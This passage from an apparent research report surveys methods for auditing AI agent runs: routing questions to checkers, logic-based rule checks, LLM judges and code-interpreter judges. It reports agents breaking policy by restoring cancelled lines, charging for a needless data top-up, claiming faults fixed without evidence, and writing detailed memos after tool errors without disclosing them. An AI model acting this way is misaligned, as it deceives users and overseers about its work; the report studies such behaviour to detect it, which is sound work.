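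You et al. list both Auto-Eval Judge and VerifiAgent under fixed rules, although Auto-Eval Judge also searches more of the log when its passages contain too little information. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a system that checks proposed solutions to reasoning problems. It first checks that a solution is complete and consistent, then works the problem out with a tool and compares the results. Auto-Eval Judge, by contrast, is not allowed to solve the task itself.

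VerifiAgent chooses a tool based on the type of reasoning a question requires. It sends mathematical problems mainly to a Python interpreter, deductive puzzles to a symbolic solver (a program that derives conclusions from formal rules), and commonsense questions to a search engine. Han and colleagues call only the deductive puzzles "logical". In an audit, the mathematical problems would also count as logical questions, because the problem statement contains everything needed to solve them.

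On the MATH dataset, VerifiAgent used Python for 98.6% of its tool calls. It always used the solver on a set of deductive puzzles and always used search on a set of commonsense questions. Han and colleagues conclude that it selects tools effectively. But each of those datasets contains one type of problem, so a rule that chose the tool by the dataset's name would have done as well. ReWild, a mixed dataset, was a harder test. Python made up 84.5% of tool use there, the solver 11.2% and search 4.3%. Without a record of the right tool for each problem, we can't tell from those shares how many choices were correct.

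Removing the tools lowered VerifiAgent's accuracy from 85% to 75% on MATH and from 84% to 78% on the commonsense questions. This is decent evidence that the tools help, but it doesn't test the routing. The benefit may also depend on the model. The original experiments used GPT-4o. You et al. ran VerifiAgent with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, and it scored only 45.5%.

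*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks solutions to maths problems that include a picture. Before judging each step, the model writes a plan that identifies whether the step needs a look at the picture, outside knowledge or a check of the logic. Its only tool sends questions about the picture to another model, so it handles steps that need knowledge or logic itself.

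In one printed example, a solution adds up a product's sales in four stores, read from a chart. The model queries the tool for the four values, receives 119, 177, 116 and 159, and adds them itself to get 571. The sum is right, but only the model checked it. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully cover complex logical or calculation errors, and suggest adding a code interpreter.

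They also report that the larger of their two models called the tool on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the type of step and not to whether the step is right. They may be right, but a model that called the tool at random would also produce similar rates.

Audit questions, like the sales example, can mix factual and logical parts in one step. "Did the agent report the true mean?" requires both official figures and arithmetic. Under either label, a checker chosen for one part would also have to do the other, so it is safer to split the question before routing it.

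### What misrouting costs

If a judge sends a factual question to a single model call, the model answers from memory or from the log, so the false figure for town B is likely to pass. The resulting "yes" looks like any other, so nobody has a reason to check it again. The same can happen when a question that needs computation goes to a model that only reads.

Mistakes in the other direction, such as sending a simple sum to a team with a web browser, mostly waste money, but they can also change the answer. For example, a checker that searches the web may be asked whether the agent *recorded* 38,500 for town B, find the official figure of 35,800, and answer "no" because it checked the fact about the town instead of the agent's record.

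*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a similar imbalance for a different division, between rules that a fixed procedure can settle and rules that need a judge's interpretation. Suppose that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates, and using a judge instead adds an unnecessary model call that shows up in the bill. Whether a conflict is *material* needs judgement. Code that only looks for the mention of a conflict would approve every disclosure that mentions one, and nobody would have assessed whether it was material. The dangerous mistake here is sending a question to code, while in Auto-Eval Judge it is sending one to a lone model. In both cases, the checker can't settle the question but returns an answer anyway.

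A language model may be nearly as accurate as code at simple checks of a log. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, compared a code verifier with two language models. The checks included whether the agent had called a required tool and whether it had opened an account tool before verifying the caller. Across 733 individual checks, one model agreed with the code 727 times and the other 726 times. These figures don't exactly measure accuracy, because the code also made mistakes, such as misreading spoken postal codes. Still, the main drawback of using a model for checks like these is probably the price of running it.

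Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, come closest to measuring the damage from choosing the wrong checker. Their system picks the better of two answers to a request. A language model acts as a router, reading the request and short descriptions of two checkers and choosing which to use. One checker looks for factual errors, and the other writes and runs code to test requirements such as a maximum length. Peng and colleagues replaced the router with an ideal assignment, which always used the factual checker on two benchmarks about facts and the code-based checker on a benchmark about instructions.

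| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B as router | Same, ideal assignment | GPT-4o mini as router | Same, ideal assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (facts) | 66.4% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| JudgeBench (facts) | 52.9% | 73.1% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 66.9% | 68.5% | 75.5% | 77.5% |

Poor routing lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 20 percentage points with the small Llama model, and on every benchmark by 2 to 4 points with GPT-4o mini. When Peng and colleagues replaced the Llama system's code-based checker with a plain model score, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 57.5%, which suggests that the unsuitable checker had been lowering accuracy. These tests used pairs of written answers rather than agent runs, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. Better routing also doesn't make a weak checker more accurate. Even with the ideal assignment, the GPT-4o mini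 version chose wrongly in 22% to 30% of cases.

Small error rates add up over a list of questions. A judge that routes each question correctly 85% of the time will route all five questions on a list correctly only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), if its mistakes are independent. That figure overstates the damage to the verdict, because a misrouted question can still get a right answer, as the St. Petersburg example shows.

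### How well models sort questions

Rhodes measured sorting directly in October 2026. The study asked four models to label 832 predicates, which are single conditions taken from rules and instructions, as either "decidable" by a fixed procedure or needing judgement. This distinction differs from the one between factual and logical questions. The population of town B is a factual question, but it is decidable by looking it up. "Was the agent's reply courteous?" needs judgement even though the trace contains the reply. The closest match in Auto-Eval Judge is the second label, coding or reasoning. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for the first label.

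The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 231 predicates from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, their agreement collapsed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, fell from between 0.92 and 0.99 to between 0.20 and 0.50. The rates that Rhodes reports for these predicates correspond to the following counts:

| Router | Judgement cases sent to code (of 78) | Decidable cases sent to a judge (of 153) | Sorted correctly (of 231) |
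|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 17 | 18 | 196 (85%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 37 | 165 (71%) |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 83 | 143 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 113 | 117 (51%) |
| Everything to code | 78 | 0 | 153 (66%) |

Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a router when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Two of the four models were less accurate than a rule that sends everything to code, but that rule would still be a bad choice because it makes the silent mistake in all 78 cases where it is possible. GPT-4o makes it only once, but sends three-quarters of the decidable cases to a judge.

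A model can be cautious on some questions and not on others. On 73 predicates from the rules of a working credit agent, GPT-4o wrongly called 71% of the judgement cases decidable, the highest rate of the four models. Rhodes suspects that the wording of the rules caused these errors. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Checking this looks like a simple lookup, but the agent writes the field itself, so reading it shows only what the agent recorded.

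These measurements have weaknesses. A language model supplied the reference labels for the legal texts. Of the 24 judgement cases in the credit agent's rules, the firm's own documents marked 20 as suitable for both methods. The four models looked more cautious when compared with a person's sorting of 53 of the financial rules, sending 45–85% of the decidable rules to a judge and only 3–18% of the others to code. The four models are also old. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did worse, calling 92% of the credit agent's judgement cases decidable, but this is weak evidence about the best current models.

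Rhodes tried to reduce disagreement between the models with a clearer prompt that included a decision procedure and eight worked examples. Disagreement on the AI Act fell from 65% of predicates to 34%, but across the legal texts, the models' new consensus was right only 57.7% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, it was right 75.9% of the time. Because consistent labels can still be wrong, anyone who adds definitions of "factual" and "logical" to a router's prompt should test the router's labels against a human's.

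### Routing less, or in advance

A simpler design sends every question to the best-equipped checker. Magentic-One can reason as well as browse and run code, so Auto-Eval Judge could have given it all the questions. Bhonsle and colleagues did not report a comparison with this design, so their results don't show whether sorting improved the verdicts or only reduced the compute needed to reach them.

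Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteAudit*, show why such a baseline matters. They trained routers to choose which of several verifiers to consult about answers to school maths problems, and compared them with the best fixed set of verifiers. In three of the four set-ups, one well-chosen verifier call matched the full set. At the main penalty they set on verifier calls, 480 training runs across six families of router produced no gain over the best fixed choice. If they had compared the routers only with "consult every verifier", they would have credited the routers with a reduction in verifier calls that a fixed choice also achieves.

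Routing could still help in audits despite this result. The verifiers in that study all judged the same kind of question and tended to make the same mistakes, so choosing between them could achieve little. An audit can choose between checkers that differ much more, such as a web search and a calculator. Hu and colleagues also found that a perfect router might have gained up to 3 to 5 percentage points, and their method would have missed a true 3-point gain more than half the time.

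Another option is to decide the types of evidence before writing any questions. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent writes a program to verify other agents' work. The surrounding software first gives the agent a list of the program's inputs, each tagged with its type of evidence, and every check must be based on something in that list. For the three towns, the list might contain the trace and the saved file but no census. Nothing in the list would then support a check of town B's population, and this gap would be visible before the audit began.

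Rhodes instead tests the check itself. A model writes the code that a rule seems to call for, and the router accepts the code only if tests show that it reads fields the agent can't write, gives a different result when those fields change, and gives the same result when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's rules, relying on the four models' unanimous label let through 41 cases, 7 of them wrong. The tests let through 20, 3 of them wrong. The error rate is barely lower, 15% instead of 17%, and about half as many rules skip the expensive judge. Requiring fields that the agent can't write is still sensible, because it stops a router from treating the agent's own statement as proof.

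## Answering logical questions by reading or querying the trace

By Huang's test, the trace contains enough information to answer every logical question, but a checker still has to work out the answer. The checker can be a fixed program that searches the recorded events, a language model that reads the trace, or a hybrid in which a model extracts small facts from the trace and a program combines them.

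### Querying recorded events with a program

Agent software usually records each tool call with separate fields for the tool's name, inputs and result. A program can query these fields. For example, it can check whether the towns agent opened a source for each town before answering. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

Rules about the order of events need a more exact notation. Huang uses temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The telecom rule about ended contracts becomes

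G ∀*ℓ* ( *e*(*ℓ*) ⇒ G ¬*Exec*(*resume*(*ℓ*)) ).

Here G means "at this step and every later one", ∀*ℓ* means "for every phone line *ℓ*", ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The predicate *e*(*ℓ*) is true once a returned record has shown that the line's contract has ended, and *Exec*(*resume*(*ℓ*)) is true when the agent restores the line. The whole formula means that once the agent has received a record showing that a line's contract has ended, it never restores that line.

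Run b183c7f2 breaks the rule:

| Step | What the trace records | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | The agent looks up line L1002, which is suspended, with a contract end date of 31 January 2025 | *e*(L1002) becomes true |
| 14–27 | The customer's overdue bill gets paid | None |
| 28 | The agent restores L1002 | *Exec*(*resume*(L1002)) is true |
| 37 | The agent hands the customer over to a human | None |

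From step 10 onwards, the formula forbids restoring L1002. The agent restores it at step 28, and this one exception makes the whole formula false. The backward-looking version of the rule is

G ∀*ℓ* ( *Exec*(*resume*(*ℓ*)) ⇒ ¬O *e*(*ℓ*) ),

where O means "at this step or an earlier one". This version is easy to program. The checker goes through the trace once, keeps a list of lines with ended contracts, and reports a violation if the agent restores a line on the list.

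The benchmark nevertheless gave this run full marks, because its outcome check required only that the agent hand the customer over to a human.

Huang checked 20 such rules on 456 runs, made up of four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The rules came from the help desk's policy and troubleshooting guide, and people audited them before use. One formatting rule forbids the agent from writing text and calling a tool in the same message. The agent broke it in 452 runs, so the following counts leave it out:

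| | Broke no rule | Broke at least one rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the outcome check | 65 | 160 | 225 |
| Failed the outcome check | 53 | 178 | 231 |
| Total | 118 | 338 | 456 |

The outcome check marked 231 runs as failures, the rules flagged 338, and together they caught 391. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 71% broke at least one rule. The contract rule applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

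A program finds only the failures that someone has written a rule for. In one of the 53 runs in the table's lower left cell, the agent worked for 49 steps, broke none of the rules and never fixed the customer's fault. A program with no coding errors can also give wrong verdicts if someone misread the policy. Huang had a second program written separately from the same rule texts, and the two agreed on all 9,120 verdicts (20 rules on 456 runs). This is good evidence against coding errors, but both programs would share any misreading of the policy.

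Checking some rules also requires information that an ordinary trace lacks. Four of the 20 rules apply only when the customer's phone has a particular fault, and the checker read the fault from the benchmark's own task records. Those four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations in the study. A company auditing real calls would not have such records, so it could not run these checks in the same way.

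Fixed checks can also reject valid routes, as Anthropic warned. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, which found that rule-based evaluation often underestimates agents' success for this reason. Language models acting as judges often overestimated agents' success.

### Checking an action against the agent's own reading

An agent can follow every rule and still act against information it has already looked up. In another telecom run, 418e4cc9, a customer has no mobile data connection. The agent looks up the customer's usage, finds that they have used 8.7 of 15 GB, and tells them that they have not reached the limit. After several repairs fail, it looks up the usage again, gets the same figure, and tells the customer that plenty of data is left. At step 48 it sells the customer an extra gigabyte for $2.

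The sale broke none of the rules about top-ups. The agent had checked the usage and the price, and the one gigabyte it sold was below the limit of two. But the only reason for a top-up is that the customer has run out of data, and the agent had twice read that the customer had data left. The run failed the outcome check, but a failing score doesn't reveal the needless charge.

Huang's support check is designed to catch such actions. It represents the agent's information as a network of arguments. Some of these rest on others, and some contradict each other. An action is "grounded" if the network contains an argument for it, and that argument and everything it rests on still stand. A run fails the check if

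F ∃*a* ( *Exec*(*a*) ∧ ¬*grounded*(*a*) ),

which means that at some step (F), the agent carries out an action *a* that is not grounded. In the top-up run, the argument for the sale rests on "the data is exhausted". The two usage readings contradict that premise, so it doesn't stand, and the sale is not grounded.

Building this network from a conversation requires an interpreter, which can misread what was said. Huang's experiment avoided that problem by replacing the network with two fixed tests. A top-up had to follow a reading that the allowance was exhausted. A final claim that the fault was fixed had to follow a healthy diagnostic result obtained after the agent's last change to the system.

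The two tests flagged 117 runs, including 71 that had passed the outcome check. Only five contained an unsupported top-up. Unsupported closing claims were more common, with no such diagnostic to support 123 of the 181 claims that the fault was fixed. The support check mainly made the diagnosis more specific. It raised the number of flagged runs only from 391 to 401, because most of the 117 runs had already failed the outcome check or broken a rule.

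An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and in one flagged run the agent's unsupported action turned out to be right. An action can also have support and still break a rule, as when an agent makes every required check and then restores a line whose contract has ended. Auditors should therefore use separate verification questions to ask whether the agent had grounds for an action and whether the action was allowed.

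### Having a language model read the trace

Many logical questions are hard to write as a program, such as whether an agent followed a user's request to keep its explanations brief or to avoid revealing its hidden instructions. An agent can reveal an instruction by paraphrasing it, which a language model can recognise but a search for the exact words would miss.

The best test of this ability is RuVerBench, a June 2026 benchmark from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It has 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items, the outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. Only the other 843 test whether a judge can read a trace, because their outputs are the full traces of coding agents, averaging 49,400 tokens.

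Two groups independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and the team rechecked the evidence for the rest. The whole effort took about 500 hours.

Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed requirements that called for personal taste or combined several conditions. They also removed those that depended on missing outside information, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date" information when nothing specified the date. RuVerBench therefore measures how well a judge checks requirements against the evidence it is given. The items in its "facts" category are logical questions in this report's terms, because the judge checks whether a report contains the required facts and evidence and doesn't research whether they are true.

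The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because the coding agents met 698 of the 843 requirements. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 83% on ordinary accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy. Peng and colleagues calculate the score for each category and average the results.

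| | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Categories | Format, numbers, logic, facts | Task, planning, tools, rules |
| Weakest categories across models | Logic, facts | Tools, rules |

The human scores compare each group's original labels with the final ones. On reports, the best models are about as accurate as a careful person. On coding traces, their accuracy falls between that of the two human groups. The 18 models tested all date from before June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

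A judge that scores 89.4 can still raise many false alarms. If it is wrong on 10.6% of both the met and the unmet requirements, it would wrongly reject about 74 of the 843 coding items and correctly reject about 130. More than a third of its "no" answers would then be wrong, compared with about 2% of its "yes" answers. When agents meet most requirements, an auditor should recheck the "no" answers before acting on them.

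The "tools" category covers whether the agent used its tools correctly and followed up on their results. The "rules" category covers safety, project and communication rules. Both require the judge to track details across a long trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 86 and 88 in the other three coding categories but only 72.1 on "tools". The "tools" category has only about 92 items, and probably few of them are unmet requirements, so a few mistakes can change the score a lot.

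Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error in leading models' judgments. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts incomplete evidence. For instance, one requirement was that all the information in a report fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini accepted the report because of its stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text. In "requirement expansion", the judge adds a condition. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the required software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter necessary.

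The strongest models make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding traces. On the coding traces, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. An auditor could therefore give each question to two different models and send any disagreements to a person.

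Peng and colleagues also tested different ways to run a judge on a fifth of the items. Asking several questions in one call saves money, but it lowered accuracy on coding traces. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two questions per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. On the shorter reports, the changes were small and mixed. Stricter instructions raised one weak model's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi's by 9.2.

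Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps only if the judge is usually right about that question. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, a majority of three is correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.896, but for *p* = 0.4 it is 0.352, which is worse than a single answer. Most models gained a few points from three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on coding traces with nine votes, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the items and voting made those errors consistent.

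RuVerBench gives the judge its question in advance. A model can also read a trace and look for errors of any kind, which is harder. Jia and colleagues compared one general judge with a set of specialised judges that each looked for one type of problem, such as poor tool choice or departures from the plan. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in 59 traces of research tasks. The specialised judges found 267 of these errors and correctly located 241, while the general judge found 154 and correctly located 138.

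Those totals count an error as found if any specialised judge caught it, and false alarms don't lower them. Only 37% of the plan-quality judge's alarms matched errors that the annotators had assigned to it, compared with 76% for the logical-consistency judge. The specialised judges also received worked examples from similar traces. They look useful for finding places that a person should inspect, but their alarms are weak evidence of an error.

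### Extracting small facts and combining them

A model may read each fact in a trace correctly and still combine them wrongly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day too early. A judge weighing several requirements at once can easily miss the date error.

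FormalJudge uses a language model to extract simple facts, such as the two dates and the total cost, but ordinary software reads any value stored in a structured field. Another model call writes the requirements as logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that tests whether formulas hold, then calculates the verdict. In the Paris example, the budget formula is true and the date formula is false, so the run fails.

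The example also contains a translation error. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the arrival day, but the formula also accepts later start dates. A booking from 17 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a room for a night. The solver applies whatever formula it receives, so it can't detect that the formula differs from the request.

FormalJudge's clearest results come from a test of deception. Agents had to read a file and produce something from it, such as a policy memo. In one version of each task, Zhou and colleagues broke the tools, so reading the file returned an error or irrelevant text. FormalJudge then answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each run, including whether a tool had reported an error, whether the agent had produced a substantive answer, and whether it had told the user about any problem. The model was given only the part of the trace relevant to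 each question. For example, it was given the task and the final answer to decide whether the agent had disclosed a problem.

A program then looked for five patterns of deception. The simplest is

*tool error* ∧ *substantive answer* ∧ ¬*problem disclosed*,

where ∧ means "and". In one run, the agent tried to read a briefing on media ethics and received only an error message. It wrote a detailed memo on the briefing's "ethical dilemmas" anyway. A plain judge called the run honest, apparently because the memo was coherent. FormalJudge extracted "yes", "yes" and "no" for the three facts and correctly called it deceptive.

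Zhou and colleagues tested the method on runs by seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven:

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge given a tidied trace | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (safe use of tools) | 59.9% | 65.3% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (bookings and deliveries) | 66.2% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (the deception test) | 65.4% | 73.9% | 93.7% |

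The gain on the deception test is large, but the comparison is uneven. Zhou and colleagues expected a run with broken tools to be deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. The formula above checks for almost exactly that pattern. They asked the plain judge only whether the agent was "honest or deceptive", without giving it that definition. Some of the gain may therefore come from FormalJudge having a better description of what to look for. The figures on the other two benchmarks measure agreement between models, because the reference labels came from language models, including the one that served as the judge.

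The solver probably contributes less than the small questions do. Once each fact is recorded as "yes" or "no", a few lines of ordinary code can combine them just as reliably. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from the language model, which may break up the user's request wrongly or misread the trace. Small questions seem to suit small models. With FormalJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by an agent about ten times its size.

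*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly to check what agents say. Six agents play a game in which one is an impostor. They move between ten rooms, and at meetings they discuss who was where before voting on whom to eject. A language model, GPT-5.5, splits each statement into claims with a person, a room and a time. A program reconstructs every player's movements from the game's log and checks the claims against them.

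Suppose an agent says, "I was in the kitchen the whole time and saw Bob there." The model extracts one claim about the speaker's location and another about a sighting. The program then checks the log to see which room the speaker was in at each moment and whether the two players could see each other. It marks each claim as true, false, right about the activity but wrong about the room, or only briefly true. If the log doesn't have enough information to decide, the program marks the claim "unverifiable."

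Human reviewers found that the system extracted and judged 199 of 200 sampled claims correctly. In a separate sample of 20 statements, it found 220 of the 223 claims that a person found. Across 270 games, 15.1% of the honest players' checkable claims about locations and sightings were false, so agents often misreport even when they have no reason to lie.

QUACK's accuracy depends on the game having a small, fixed set of rooms and actions, and on a log that records the complete state of the game world at every moment. Even so, extracting claims remains somewhat subjective. When Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 to extract claims from one set of games, the number of claims rose from 60.4 to 71.6 per game. The breakdown of the evidence behind accusations stayed stable, but an auditor who reports a count of false claims should also name the model that extracted them.

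### Plans and self-reports mistaken for evidence

A model can confuse what an agent wrote with what it did, whether the model reads the trace or extracts facts from it. Bhonsle and colleagues found that when Auto-Eval Judge retrieved passages from an agent's plan, its checker treated the planned actions as completed and reached wrong verdicts. In the St. Petersburg run, one retrieved passage included the instruction to "cross-check any findings", which came from the plan the agent wrote before starting. If an auditor had asked whether the agent cross-checked its findings, that passage could easily have produced a "yes" even if it had not.

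Role-play tasks caused a different confusion because some questions asked about fictional events, such as Van Helsing's vampire hunt, as if they could have happened. A strict judge would answer "no" however well the agent played its part, while a lenient one might answer "yes" because the events happened in the agent's story. It is better to ask whether the agent's reply describes the investigation in character, since the judge can answer that by reading the reply.

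Counting only tool calls and their results as evidence of action keeps plans from being mistaken for actions. RuVerBench's human annotators followed this rule. Under their guidelines, a plan to do something does not establish that the agent did it, and annotators were to inspect both the call and its result where relevant, because a call can fail, as the attempt to read the media ethics briefing did. The printed prompt for the models did not include this rule. It instructed them to inspect the agent's text, reasoning and tool calls, which may have made some of their errors more likely.

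*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule into its software. The benchmark tests whether agents follow written procedures for tasks such as database work. Where possible, a program checks each step by searching for a pattern in the structured fields of the tool calls, so the agent's narration can't produce a match. In the towns example, searching for "census" only in the addresses the agent opened would avoid matching the sentence "I will check the census," which a search of the whole trace would match. When a step needs a language model to judge it, the model receives one question at a time and must base its answer on the tool calls and the files produced, not on what the agent said it intended.

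The agent's messages are still the right evidence for questions about what it said, such as whether it disclosed a tool failure, stayed in character or reported a mean of 45,200. An auditor can write "Did the agent tell the user that it had checked the sources?" and "Did the agent open the sources?" as separate questions, and name the part of the trace that can answer each.

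## When a code interpreter helps with logical questions

A code interpreter runs code for the judge. If that code reads only the trace, it can compute answers to logical questions that a judge often gets wrong by reading, but it can't find town B's true population because it adds no knowledge of the world.

### Which questions gain from code

| Kind of check | Example | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
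| Counting | Is the reply under 200 words? | Splits the text and counts the words |
| Arithmetic | Does the reported mean follow from the recorded numbers? | Recalculates the mean |
| Dates | Does the hotel stay start on the day the flight arrives? | Compares the two dates |
| Format | Is the output a valid Python program? | Runs a parser |
| Set comparison | Did the agent open all 15 files it had to update? | Finds the files missing from the second list |
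| Behaviour of submitted code | Does the charting function work on a table with a text column? | Runs it on such a table |

Some of these need a fact from outside before the code can run. A deadline in business days, for example, depends on public holidays.

Code adds little to questions about tone, intent or the adequacy of an explanation. A program can count an agent's apologies, but the count doesn't establish that the reply was courteous. Similarly, a list of the files an agent deleted doesn't show why it deleted them.

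*Gecko* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured this contrast on a narrow task, checking the inputs that agents give to tools. Fixed rules checked that each required input was present and had the right type, and they caught every error of that kind. Three language models checked whether the inputs made sense, and they caught between 63% and 71% of the errors. For example, a tool that returns share prices needs a ticker symbol such as "AAPL". "Apple Inc." is also text, so it passes the type check, and a checker can tell it is wrong only by reading the tool's description.

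### The three towns in code

A judge could check the mean in the three-towns run with four lines of Python:

```python
recorded = {"A": 41200, "B": 38500, "C": 52900}
reported = 45200
mean = sum(recorded.values()) / len(recorded)
print(mean, round(mean) == reported)
```

The program prints `44200.0 False`, so the reported mean doesn't follow from the recorded numbers.

The program can't detect the false figure for B. It would have printed `True` if the agent had reported a mean of 44,200, and `False` if the agent had reported the correct mean, 43,300. It also doesn't check whether the agent opened its sources or saved its file.

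The program also can't detect a copying mistake by the judge, which typed the numbers into the first line. If the judge had typed 35,800 for B, the program would have returned 43,300, which is the correct mean of the mistyped list. For longer tables, the code should load the numbers from the recorded tool calls.

The last line accepts a mean rounded to the nearest whole number but rejects "about 44,000". Whether that is too strict depends on the task, so the judge has to read the user's request to decide.

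### Training a judge to use an interpreter

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to write and run Python while judging. Their system, TIR-Judge, judges written answers to a prompt instead of agent runs. At step *k*, the model writes some reasoning *r*ₖ and a program *c*ₖ, and the interpreter returns the output *o*ₖ. The software adds all three to the history, which the model reads before its next step:

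*s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ + *c*ₖ + *o*ₖ.

The loop continues until the model gives a verdict. Because the history includes error messages, the model can repair a program that crashed.

The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward was

*R* = *R*c × (0.1 + 0.9*T*).

Here *R*c is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if the model followed the required format, its code ran without errors and it made at most three calls to the interpreter. A right verdict earns 1 if *T* is 1 and 0.1 otherwise, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, where code adds little, the model earned the full reward only if it didn't use the interpreter.

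In one printed example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote code that counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B. The code also found that only A was all in capitals, so the judge correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B, the model from which Xu and colleagues trained this judge, counted by reading and got 23 and 20. It concluded that both answers had too few Os, then preferred B because B had "more", although by its own count B had fewer.

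### Access without training

Giving a judge an interpreter doesn't reliably make it more accurate. The table shows average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of tests with known right answers in areas such as maths, science, code and instruction-following:

| Judge | Method | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Scores each answer separately | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Compares two answers | 65.5 | 65.7 |
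| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scores each answer separately | 61.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Compares two answers | 74.8 | 78.0 |

Qwen's fall combines two opposite changes. When Qwen scored answers separately, the interpreter raised its accuracy on maths from 64.2 to 72.4 but lowered its accuracy on instruction-following from 57.4 to 34.0, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may be one reason. If the judge's code finds that both answers meet a requirement, the judge may give them the same score and so fail to rank the better one first. Crashes can't explain much of the fall, because only about 6% of Qwen's code had syntax or format errors. After training, the 8B judge scored 77.8 on the same instruction-following test.

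Gemini's gain when comparing two answers was also uneven. More than half of it came from instruction-following, where accuracy rose from 75.0 to 84.0. On the other five benchmarks in the paper, Gemini scored 0.2 to 3.3 points lower with the interpreter.

Training improves a judge in ways unrelated to code, so Xu and colleagues also trained the same models on the same data with code execution disabled. The judges that could run code were more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judges were slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the interpreter itself helps, because the judges differed only in their access to code.

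Another result, from RewardBench 2, fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence. On this benchmark, a judge picks the best of several answers. The trained 8B judge beat Claude Opus 4 on maths, 84.1 to 74.9, but lost on facts, 64.8 to 82.7. An interpreter can help with maths but not with facts. However, the two models also differ in their training, and Opus 4 may remember more facts. A second version of TIR-Judge, which first learned from a stronger model's examples, had the same interpreter but scored only 72.7 on maths, below Opus 4.

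### Hard code, easy code and maths

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added tools to existing judges without training them. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code might help, and its answers determine which tools run. One tool checks facts by web search. The other two use OpenAI's code interpreter, one to test code and one to check maths. A model then reads the results and picks the better of two responses. If no tool looks useful, the original judge decides.

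The largest gains came on 310 pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. A simple judge built on GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the correct solution in 31% of pairs without tools and 71% with them. The accuracy of ArenaHard, a judge with a more elaborate prompt, rose from 38% to 72%.

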